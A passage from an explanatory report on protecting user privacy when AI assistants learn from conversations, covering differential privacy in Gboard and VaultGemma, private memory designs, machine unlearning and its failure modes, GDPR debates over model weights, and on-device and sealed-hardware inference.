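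DP-SGD can add less noise because it chooses each batch at random, but Google can't choose phones this way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that a phone takes part only when it meets conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection. DP-FTRL's privacy guarantee doesn't require random sampling.

In each round, at least 6,500 phones train the current model on their own text, and each phone clips its total change to the model to a fixed length. The server adds the changes together with noise from the tree and updates the model. A timer on each phone then stops it from taking part again for one to six days, depending on the model.

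The timer matters because training uses the same phones repeatedly. If a language has a million phones and each round uses 6,500, every phone will have taken part after about 153 rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, the average phone would take part about 20 times. Languages with more speakers can spread the training across more phones, as in some of the models that Xu and colleagues report.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Most times one phone took part | ρ | Change in accuracy | Model it replaced |
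|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% | Simple word statistics |
| English, United States | 13 million | 7 | 1.31 | +0.11% | Neural network without privacy |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 3 | 0.35 | +0.48% | Earlier private network |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% | Neural network without privacy |

The US and Brazilian results are the most informative, because the older models had no privacy guarantee and were about as accurate as their replacements. Pretraining on public web pages cut about 1,000 rounds from the private part of the training.

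Google strengthened the Spanish model's guarantee after launching the model in February 2022. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) described it at launch as, to Google's knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal guarantee. Its ρ was 0.81, which the simple formula converts to an ε of about 9.4 at Google's δ of one in ten billion. Google's tighter calculation gives 8.9. A longer timer and other changes lowered ε to 5.37, and a refined version of DP-FTRL lowered it to 3.42.

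By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 such models with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69, according to Xu and Zhang. A later Brazilian model achieved the lowest value, 0.994, by using more than 12,000 phones a round and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) says that Google requires differential privacy for all new language models it trains this way for the keyboard.

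These are the best examples of the method in real use, but a large assistant would be a much harder case. The keyboard models in the 2023 paper had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and chose from a list of 10,000 to 30,000 words. The guarantee covers each phone separately, so someone with two phones gets less protection. Google's server adds the noise, so the guarantee protects people from those who see the finished model but not from the server itself. For two of the models, Google also used a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the phones' changes.

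Each published figure covers one model, but the same phone can help train several. Google's German next-word model had a ρ of 0.48, and a second German model that ranks candidate words during typing had a ρ of 0.89. A phone that took part fully in both has a total ρ of 1.37, which the simple formula converts to an ε of about 12.6.

### When one missing chat shifts all the others

A user may want to hide that they used a service at all. Chan and colleagues call this participation privacy, and their July 2026 paper shows why ordinary continual release does not provide it.

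In the usual analysis of a stream, one item is replaced with another and the rest stay in place, but removing an item moves all the later ones. Suppose a company trains on chats in batches of 100, in order of arrival. Without the fifth chat, chat 101 would have been in the first batch, chat 201 in the second, and so on. Every batch would change, whereas the proof for the tree assumes that only one does.

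Chan and colleagues solve this with a queue that holds incoming chats and releases them in groups of random size between U and 2U. The random boundaries hide the shift, so one extra or missing chat changes at most two neighbouring groups. The software then clips the gradients, averages them within each group and feeds the averages into the tree. For a total ε of 1, a developer could allocate 0.5 to hiding the boundaries and 0.5 to the tree. The tree would then have to run at an ε of 0.25, because two groups may change.

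The guarantee covers both the new versions and the times at which they appear. It also holds when the model influences what people do next. This matters for an assistant because users who get a bad answer from Tuesday's version will type something different on Wednesday.

In exchange, the model learns from each chat a little later. U grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a stronger guarantee requires larger groups and a longer wait. The number of waiting chats rises only slowly as the stream gets longer, so the delay would probably be negligible for a service with millions of chats a day.

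The method protects one event, such as a single chat. For a user with 500 chats, ε is again 500 times as large, so the method protects someone who tried a service once better than someone who relies on it daily.

### Private updates to an adapter

Liu and colleagues published a method for private continual learning in October 2026. It trains the two small tables of a LoRA adapter, B and A, on successive batches of new material, which they call tasks.

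Noise does more damage in an adapter than in ordinary weights because the system multiplies the adapter's two tables, A and B. If training adds noise to both, their errors multiply too. Liu and colleagues therefore fix A before each task and train only B. They build A partly from the directions in which earlier private updates changed the model most, and partly from the public pretrained weights. Neither source requires accessing private data again, so choosing A this way causes no additional privacy loss.

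The whole sequence has the same privacy guarantee as the task with the weakest guarantee. Twenty tasks with an ε of 3 each therefore give an ε of 3 overall. The theorem requires every record to belong to exactly one task, and the researchers state that it does not directly protect a user who contributes records to several. For a user with records in all twenty, adding the ε values of the tasks gives 60.

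The same condition rules out replaying old examples, even though private training increases the need for replay. A model trained with ordinary private LoRA at an ε of 3 learned each new task about as well as it did without privacy. But after 15 further tasks, its accuracy on the early ones was 44.20%, compared with 51.17% without privacy. A developer who replays stored conversations to close that gap uses the same records in more than one task and loses the privacy guarantee.

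The new method reduced the damage. The table shows the accuracy over all classes after 20 tasks on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 pictures in varied styles.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on both tables | 3.26% | 45.83% |
| A fixed, only B trained | 34.45% | 64.54% |
| A built from earlier updates and public weights | 48.69% | 68.14% |

All these experiments used an image classifier, so the size of the benefit for a language model that learns from chats is unknown.

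### VaultGemma and the price in accuracy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 27B model. The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with a recent model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

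| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the loss in performance at about five years of progress. Privacy does not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. The large loss on TriviaQA makes sense, though, because the training software handles a fact that appears in only a few documents much as it handles a private detail that is equally rare.

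The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact appears in just one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences. Identical sequences count as separate units, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the rule for groups, a short document that Google used seven times has an ε of 14.

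Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples from its training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested repeated passages, where the guarantee is weakest. They gave the model the first half of each of about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of them, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, since no memorisation was detected for passages that appear once and protection was only modest for those that appear many times.

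A per-sequence guarantee would therefore be a poor fit for chat data, because people repeat their names, employers and illnesses from one conversation to the next. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level privacy would be a better choice where each piece of data clearly belongs to a user. The figure to ask for from an assistant that trains on chats is a total ε for everything one user contributed, across all the updates that used it. Google publishes such details for its keyboard, including the number of rounds and how often one phone took part, so customers of an assistant can reasonably ask for them too.

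A company can also start from an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes on user data. This protects the users' chats but not anything the model memorised in pretraining. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) demonstrated the process on Gemma models with the software library Google had used for VaultGemma. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes training only selected parts of a model, says private fine-tuning "still often suffers from substantial utility degradation", meaning that the model loses accuracy.

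### A memory that has to answer its owner

Ordinary differential privacy can't apply to everything an assistant with a memory outputs, because it would require the assistant to give almost the same answers whether or not the user had ever mentioned, for example, having epilepsy. But a user with epilepsy who asks about hiring a car wants an answer that takes the diagnosis into account.

Joint differential privacy solves this by leaving out what the system tells the user in question. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) applies it to systems that learn from one user after another. In simplified notation, the requirement is

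$$\Pr[M_{-k}(U) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M_{-k}(U') \in S] + \delta$$

U and U′ are two sequences of users that differ only in user k, and M₋ₖ is everything the system outputs except its answers to that user. The answers to user k can depend on the diagnosis to any extent, but the answers to all other users, taken together, must be almost the same as if user k had been a different person. This guarantee holds even if all the other users pool what they have seen.

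An assistant that keeps a separate memory for each account and never trains on chats meets this standard with an ε of 0, as long as the separation works, because one user's data doesn't affect another user's answers. If the provider does train shared weights on chats, with user-level differential privacy, the ε for the weights is the ε for the whole system. A provider could therefore, in principle, offer both a detailed personal memory and a strong guarantee of privacy from other users.

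Joint differential privacy assumes that users do not pass on the information they receive from the system. An agent acting for a user passes on such information all the time, and the guarantee does not limit what a supplier can infer from the agent's orders.

### Limiting what outside apps can infer

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. In its example, a meal-planning app asks a user's agent for advice but is not allowed to read the agent's memory. No single answer mentions diabetes, but after a dozen suggestions that all avoid sugar, the app can guess that the user has it.

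Their system keeps the raw memory away from the language model that writes the answers. It has a fixed public list of "views", which are instructions on how to answer, such as giving advice that takes blood sugar into account. A trusted program reads the relevant memories, gives each view v a score u(v) between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the user, and picks one at random with probability

$$\Pr[v] = \frac{\exp\big(\varepsilon\, u(v) / 2\Delta\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big(\varepsilon\, u(v') / 2\Delta\big)}$$

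Δ is an upper limit on how much the memories about one protected attribute, such as diabetes, can change any score. Better views are only somewhat more likely to be chosen. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.667, a view that suits the user perfectly is 1.4 times as likely as one that does not suit them at all.

The program keeps a running total of ε for each protected attribute and adds to it whenever it reads a memory that could reveal that attribute. A note about buying cheap food for a diabetic diet, for example, might count towards both diabetes and debt. If reading a memory would push a total over the cap, the model receives a generic view instead. With a cap of 2, everything the app receives can multiply its estimated odds that the user has diabetes by at most e², or about 7.4.

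The researchers built pairs of invented users who differed in only one attribute and trained a classifier to tell them apart from 16 answers. The table gives the results for one of the three models that wrote the answers, with a cap of 2. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. The other columns give scores from 0 to 1 for personalisation the user needed and for personalisation the user's memories did not support.

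| What the model received | AUC | Needed personalisation | Unsupported personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generic view every time | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| The raw memories | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| A view picked at random, as above | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| The best-scoring view every time | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |

Random selection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance and kept most of the benefit of the memory, but some people without diabetes received advice for diabetics. The protection depends on such mistakes, because they mean an app can no longer reliably infer the reason for sugar-free suggestions. When the program always chose the best view, the answers suited people better but revealed private information about them.

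Memory helped only a little on this measure to begin with, since generic answers scored 0.426 and raw memories 0.521. In this setup the cap also allowed only three private selections per attribute, after which the user got generic answers. A person who plans meals every day would use up the budget in the first week and then have to choose between disclosing more and getting no more personal advice.

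The guarantee also doesn't cover the way most assistants search their memory. The program must choose which memories to read using only the question and a fixed layout, without looking at what the memories contain. An embedding search compares the question with the contents of each memory, so the choice of memories can reveal something about those contents. Kim and colleagues say such a search would need a private mechanism of its own, with its privacy loss added to the ledger. The policy must also list every memory that could hint at an attribute. If it omits a note about a prescription, for example, the guarantee does not cover what that note reveals.

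Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that makes answers from retrieved documents private, with the document as the unit, so the answer must be almost the same if any one document is missing. This can work for a shared library in which many documents agree, but it can't return a fact that only one document contains, and most of what a personal memory holds is facts like that.

Users can also add the randomness themselves before sending any data, which is called local differential privacy. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a profile that a user sends to a personalised model. The user marks which facts the model may have, and the software limits what the released profile reveals about the others. In tests, one version of the method disclosed less, while another kept more of the facts the user had agreed to share. Unlike noise that a provider adds during training, this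 method also protects the withheld facts from the provider. The facts the user agrees to share get no such protection, so a user who wants advice about epilepsy still has to tell the provider about it.

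## Removing a person's data from trained weights

Differential privacy limits how much a person's data can affect a model, but it still allows some effect, and the provider has to apply it before training. Many people decide only after training that they want a conversation removed. The provider can delete its stored copy within days, but this doesn't change models already trained on the conversation. Machine unlearning means changing such a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

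### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the result matches what the provider would have got by training without the data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can give different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. In simplified notation, they require that for any set S of possible models,

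$$\Pr[U(A(D), u) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus u) \in S]$$

A is the training method, D is all the data, u is the part to remove and U is the unlearning procedure. The left side is a model trained on all of D and then put through U to remove u, and the right side is a model trained on D without u.

Nobody can confirm from a model's weights alone that a person's data has been removed, because training with or without that data could produce the same weights. A company that claims exact unlearning has to show how it produced the model.

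Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and accepts some difference between the result and a model retrained without the person's data. Some methods come with a proof that this difference is small, stated with an ε and a δ like those of differential privacy. Most methods for language models have no such proof. Their developers adjust the model until tests no longer detect the data, so the claim that the data has been removed depends on how well the tests can detect it.

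### SISA and the cost of many requests

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would take far too much compute. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less, called sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The provider divides its data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. It can also train each model on its shard slice by slice, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice, and then restart from the last checkpoint before the deleted data was added. For a single request, slicing makes retraining up to 1.5 times as fast on average.

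The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If K requests fall on S shards at random and the provider handles them together, the share of shards it can expect to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

| Requests handled together | Share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

A batch of 20 deletion requests leaves about seven of the 20 shards untouched, because some shards receive more than one request. Handling the requests one at a time would mean retraining a twentieth of the data 20 times, as much work as one complete training run. Batching saves about a third of that work, but the first person to ask has to wait until the twentieth request arrives. Bourtoule and colleagues found that at three requests per shard, SISA no longer saves time over retraining everything.

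The calculation also assumes that each request affects one shard. If a provider scattered a user's 500 chats at random, removing them would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. The provider therefore has to sort its training data by user from the start.

Using more shards reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes the models worse, since each learns from less data. On simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, accuracy fell by about 19 points, and the method was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining for 39 requests. The loss was much smaller when every shard's model started from one already trained on public images. With ten shards, accuracy was then about four points lower than without sharding. For a chatbot, a plain version of SISA with 20 shards would also have to run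 20 language models to produce each token.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on what the models have revealed. It doesn't cover someone who asks for deletion because a chatbot has just repeated their address. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another.

### Why a model that keeps learning is harder to correct

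SISA works by keeping the effects of different people's data separate. A company that retrains a model every few hours mixes those effects, because each version starts from the previous one.

Suppose a user deletes a conversation that entered training 30 days ago, and the company has updated the model every five hours since then. To remove the conversation exactly, the company has to return to the last checkpoint before it and redo about 144 updates, while new updates keep arriving. If the company can redo ten updates every five hours, it will catch up after about 80 hours.

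Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that such a replay can be exact. His software records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at every step. To delete examples, it restarts training from an earlier checkpoint and replaces them with blanks that don't affect the loss. He ran each deletion twice, once from the full data with the unwanted examples masked and once from a copy that no longer contained them. The results matched bit for bit, including all 2.8 billion weights of the largest model. The record took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

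The computation is the expensive part. If m deleted records are spread at random through a training run, the share of the run that the software has to repeat is on average about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

On average, the company must rerun 50% of the training to delete one record and 95% to delete 20. Deleting a random 5% of the records from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original training run. The company must also have recorded the run from the start and kept a checkpoint from before the data arrived. Abdullah X tested the method on single processors, whereas large companies train on thousands at once.

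Replay can conflict with other privacy protections because the provider has to keep everyone else's training data to reuse it. A provider that erases its logs after 30 days can't replay an update it made 40 days ago. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) notes that most unlearning methods need data that continual learning is supposed to discard.

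With reinforcement learning, even a perfect replay of training without the deleted conversation retains some of its influence. The stored answers came from versions of the model that had learned from that conversation, and users reacted to those answers. Without it, later versions might have answered differently and received other reactions, which nobody can now collect. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) raises the general problem that after a long history of learning and unlearning, it is no longer obvious which model the result should match.

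### Running training backwards

The basic approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step. A common version moves the weights by

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \big[ \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) - \lambda \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \big]$$

The first gradient raises the loss on the data to forget, so the model becomes less likely to produce that data. The second lowers the loss on a sample of other data to preserve the model's abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. In a benchmark cited by *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent removed nearly all of the model's usefulness without the second term, and 18% with it.

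Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model by treating the unwanted text as the rejected answer in a comparison. Another method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about it. Some developers instead give the model an instruction or adjust its output, which leaves the data in the weights.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether these methods erase personal data or only hide it. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models until both answered every question about them correctly. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove a few of the facts.

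A model unlearned with one form of gradient ascent produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes and got a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers then picked the letter or digit the model rated least likely at each position, which recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. Unlearning had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the probability ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. The same test recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the postcodes.

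Training a model to say "I don't know" left the facts even easier to recover. The researchers gave the model the beginning of the answer and allowed it only characters that fit, such as digits for a birth year. The table scores the model's errors from 0 (perfect recall) to 1 (the largest error).

| Fact | Error when asked normally | Error with restricted characters |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
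| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The postcode tests covered only five people, and the 97% score counts matching characters, not complete postcodes. The attack also requires the model's probabilities, which many chatbots hide. NPO resisted the attack better, though a wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can pass an ordinary forgetting test while its weights still determine the answer.

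### How forgotten data comes back

Sometimes forgotten material returns when a company compresses the model. Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The software rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Storing weights in fewer bits can erase the changes made by unlearning. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1 and unlearning changes another from 0.300 to 0.305. With 4 bits, the gap between allowed values is 0.125, so both weights round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the gap is about 0.008 and the two weights round to different values. Developers keep such changes small on purpose to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

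Zhang and colleagues tested whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that protect general ability, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Later results are more mixed. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised one method's score on a test of remembered text from 0 to 71 but lowered another method's scores on all four tests. Hu and colleagues recovered little of their invented personal data by quantization alone. The result depends on the method and the data, so a company should test the compressed version it plans to release.

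Further training can also bring back unlearned data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned an unlearned model on general encyclopedia information about Harry Potter, and it again output memorised text from the books. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure drives this effect more than a shared topic, which is not required. Varying the form of the sentences during unlearning suppressed the effect.

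This is a particular problem for a company that keeps training on chats. The next update may contain thousands of sentences built like the deleted one, which could bring the deleted data back without any attack on the model. Adhikari and colleagues found that image models regained unlearned tasks as they learned new ones.

Rephrasing or translating a question can be enough to draw out data that a model seemed to have forgotten. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. A method passes if a statistical test can't distinguish its model from one that never learned the facts. Of seven methods they compared on three models, only their own passed in English. When they used it to remove facts from Llama 3 in English, the model also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but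 failed in Hindi script. When they removed the facts in Hindi instead, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. The facts were invented and learned in fine-tuning, so real personal data from pretraining might behave differently.

The newest methods resist relearning better than earlier ones. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists it more strongly than gradient ascent or NPO, though not as well as retraining. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a method that suppresses information in a model's hidden states, the intermediate results it calculates on the way to an answer. This made the model more resistant to relearning, adversarial prompts and repeated sampling than any other method in the comparison did. But *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that good results on plain questions do not ensure resistance to adversarial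 ones, so a provider that reports only results on plain questions has not shown that the removed data is private.

### When one request follows another

A real service would receive deletion requests continually, and the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model learned its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained language models on the same four data sets in different orders, then applied identical steps to unlearn one set. The models diverged within a few steps, and the drop in their scores on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

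Suppose two versions of a simple linear model unlearn the same data by gradient ascent on that data alone. There is a proof that the gap between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so at most one of them can end up close to a model retrained without that data. The proof does not cover what a provider could achieve by also using the remaining data or by preparing for deletion during training.

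In most of the tests, the models were slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. In one small Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 7.9 when the model had learned them in the first of four stages, but by only 0.2 when it had learned them in the last. Gradient ascent might therefore be less effective for a user who reports a mistake the next day than for one who reports it a month later.

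Repeated deletions cause other problems. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers progressively lose the ability to forget, because each deletion restricts the directions in which later ones can move the weights. When a method estimates a correction for each deletion, errors can also carry over from one request to the next. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that two or three correction steps per request can control these errors in models with roughly as many weights as training records.

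### Removing data or suppressing answers

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that "unlearning" covers two different aims, and either can succeed without the other. Removal means that a person's data had no part in producing the weights, while suppression means that the system does not output certain information.

A filter that blocks a person's phone number from a model's output leaves the number in the weights, and the filter may need its own copy of the number to detect it. If a company retrains the model without a person's records, the new model can still reveal something about that person. For example, if a user supplies the person's age and address, the model may correctly infer the person's health from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues conclude that suppressing outputs cannot satisfy a law that requires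 removal, and that removing data does not guarantee what the model will output.

Defenders of approximate methods can answer that privacy harm usually happens when someone learns the information, so making it very hard to obtain prevents most of the harm. Courts have sometimes accepted this. In a 2019 case that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links from people searching in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

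Their best reply is that an approximate method can also come with a proof. *Counterfactual Certification* shows that if the original training was differentially private, a provider can follow each deletion with a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and the guarantee does not weaken as independent requests accumulate. The amount depends on the largest number of records that one request removes. Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy still lets every record have some influence on the model, and that a model with no such influence (an ε of 0) could not learn anything.

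Whether a small, proven limit on the data's influence is enough depends on why the person wants the data gone. Such a limit protects someone who is afraid that strangers will find out about a diagnosis. But someone who never agreed to the training may object to any remaining influence, and only removal meets that objection. Methods that have only passed a benchmark have no proven limit, so they can't be defended on that basis in either case.

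### What a deletion reveals

Deleting a person's data from a model can expose it to anyone who has access to the model from both before and after the deletion. The attacker compares the two versions and looks for the phrases whose probability fell most, which is the reverse of looking for phrases that became more likely after new training. If the deleted conversation contained a gate code, the drop can reveal both the code and evidence that someone wanted it removed.

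For an attacker who has both the old and new versions of a model, a person's data can be easier to infer after a deletion than after an ordinary update. An ordinary update mixes the effects of thousands of conversations, but if the provider handles deletion requests one at a time, each deletion reflects only one person's data. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because it makes the new model independent of the deleted data while the old model still depends on it. With gradient ascent, the new model alone may be enough to reveal the data, as the postcode experiment showed.

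The provider can make it harder to compare the model before and after a removal by withdrawing the old version and by removing many people's data together in a regular update.

### Whether weights are personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. That right plainly applies to a stored conversation, but whether it applies to a model depends on whether the weights contain personal data, and European authorities have given different answers.

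In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, so people have rights over what goes into a system and what comes out, but not over the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Rather than exempt all models, authorities have to judge each case by considering the means someone is reasonably likely to use. In the UK, a draft statement by the Information Commissioner's Office accepts that erasure may require a company to retrain its model.

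Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, makes the technical case for Hamburg's position in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*. Training breaks names into fragments, so "Edward" may become "ed" and "ward", which also occur in "edit" and "forward". The model then learns how likely fragments are to follow one another and keeps no record that links a name to an address. Yeong accepts that a model can recite facts about famous people, but attributes this to probability rather than retrieval.

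Yeong's description of the mechanism is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Models have supplied private email addresses when researchers gave them only a name, so the weights can preserve the link between a person and a fact even though no row in a table contains it. Extraction experiments have also recovered personal data word for word, contrary to Yeong's claim that models paraphrase such data rather than reproduce it verbatim.

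*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief from a US policy institute, argues that the law should focus on what a model discloses rather than on its weights. Stout notes that 600,000 outputs from GPT-2 yielded only 604 confirmed cases of memorised text, and that US law generally attaches liability to disclosure or misuse. But a low average rate doesn't help someone whose details are among the exceptions, and Stout agrees that repeated text, such as email signatures, is much more likely to be reproduced.

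The Board's test fits the evidence better than a single rule for all models. A model trained on chats with strong user-level differential privacy might pass it, while one fine-tuned for several passes over the same emails probably would not. Two companies that both train on conversations could therefore have different duties toward their weights. Even if a model contains personal data, Bogen and colleagues think it would be excessive to make a company destroy the whole model because one person asked for erasure.

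### Designs that make deletion practical

A provider can keep a base model that has never trained on its users' data and regularly train a new version from it. Suppose each training run starts on the first of the month, uses the last 90 days of permitted chats and takes a week. Someone who deletes a chat on the second waits about five weeks for a model that wasn't trained on it, which is within the 45 days that California normally allows for answering a deletion request. One run can handle any number of requests, and it also leaves out chats more than 90 days old, even if nobody has deleted them.

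This arrangement works only if nothing carries over from the old versions. The provider must also rebuild its reward models and avoid training the new model on answers an old one wrote. It loses whatever it learned from older chats unless it can learn the same things again, and it has to store 90 days of conversations, which a thief or a court could obtain. The arrangement also suits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, which works best on fresh answers from the current model.

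Removable adapters allow faster deletion, but if each user has a separate one, other users don't benefit from what it learned. A compromise is to apply SISA's idea by giving each group of users its own adapter on a shared public base. With 1,000 groups, 20 deletion requests would affect at most 20 adapters, or 2% of them, compared with 64% of the shards in the earlier example. Abdullah X cites two similar designs. S3T trains separate components on separate parts of the data, and LMEraser divides private data among separately adjustable prompts. The provider still has to combine the groups' knowledge without training a new shared model on it.

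The simplest choice is not to train on users' conversations at all, which Yeong recommends for personal data in general. The assistant can still use a person's own data from its memory, but the provider loses the kind of steady improvement that Cursor gets from its customers' reactions. It could recover some of that by training only on conversations from people who have agreed, after a waiting period in which they can change their minds.

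## Keeping data from the provider with devices and sealed hardware

Retention terms, deletion settings and unlearning all depend on the provider keeping its promises. A provider can instead design its service so that it never holds readable text, by running the model either on the user's device or on servers whose operator can't read the data they process.

### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs on a phone or laptop processes the prompt and generates the answer there, so the exchange needs no server and leaves no log with the provider. Users can partly check this by turning off the network and seeing whether the feature still works, though an app could still upload the text later.

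Size limits what such models can do. Gemma 4 31B, the open model that IrregularChat adapted, needs 63 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight and about 16 at four bits per weight, which is still more than most phones have. Phone makers therefore put small models on the device and send harder requests to a server. For example, the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses a server to summarise transcripts in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*.

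An on-device model does not protect the user's data from someone who can unlock the phone, and a backup may copy the model's notes to a company's cloud. The user still depends on whoever writes the phone's software, because an update could change what the device sends.

### What happens to a prompt inside sealed hardware

Larger models can run in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so Nvidia has extended the protection to those. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the combination covers prompts, cached attention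 keys and values, generated tokens and the model's weights. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that the added delay was negligible for a large enough model.

Encryption alone doesn't tell users which program will read their text once the machine decrypts it. Remote attestation, a signed proof of which software is running, is meant to fill that gap. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, sets out the whole sequence. If someone asks WhatsApp to redraft a message about their epilepsy, it goes roughly like this:

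1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user but not which one. It connects through another company's relay, so Meta doesn't see its internet address while choosing a server.
2. The phone sends a random number. The protected machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key to itself.
3. The processor signs a report on the software it has loaded and the new public key.
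4. The phone checks the signature against a root key from AMD, which makes the processor, and checks that the software appears in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the message so that only the protected machine can read it. The model writes a new draft, and the machine encrypts it and sends it back.
6. The machine discards the message and its working data, including the keys and values that other providers often cache for later requests.

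In simplified notation, the signed report is

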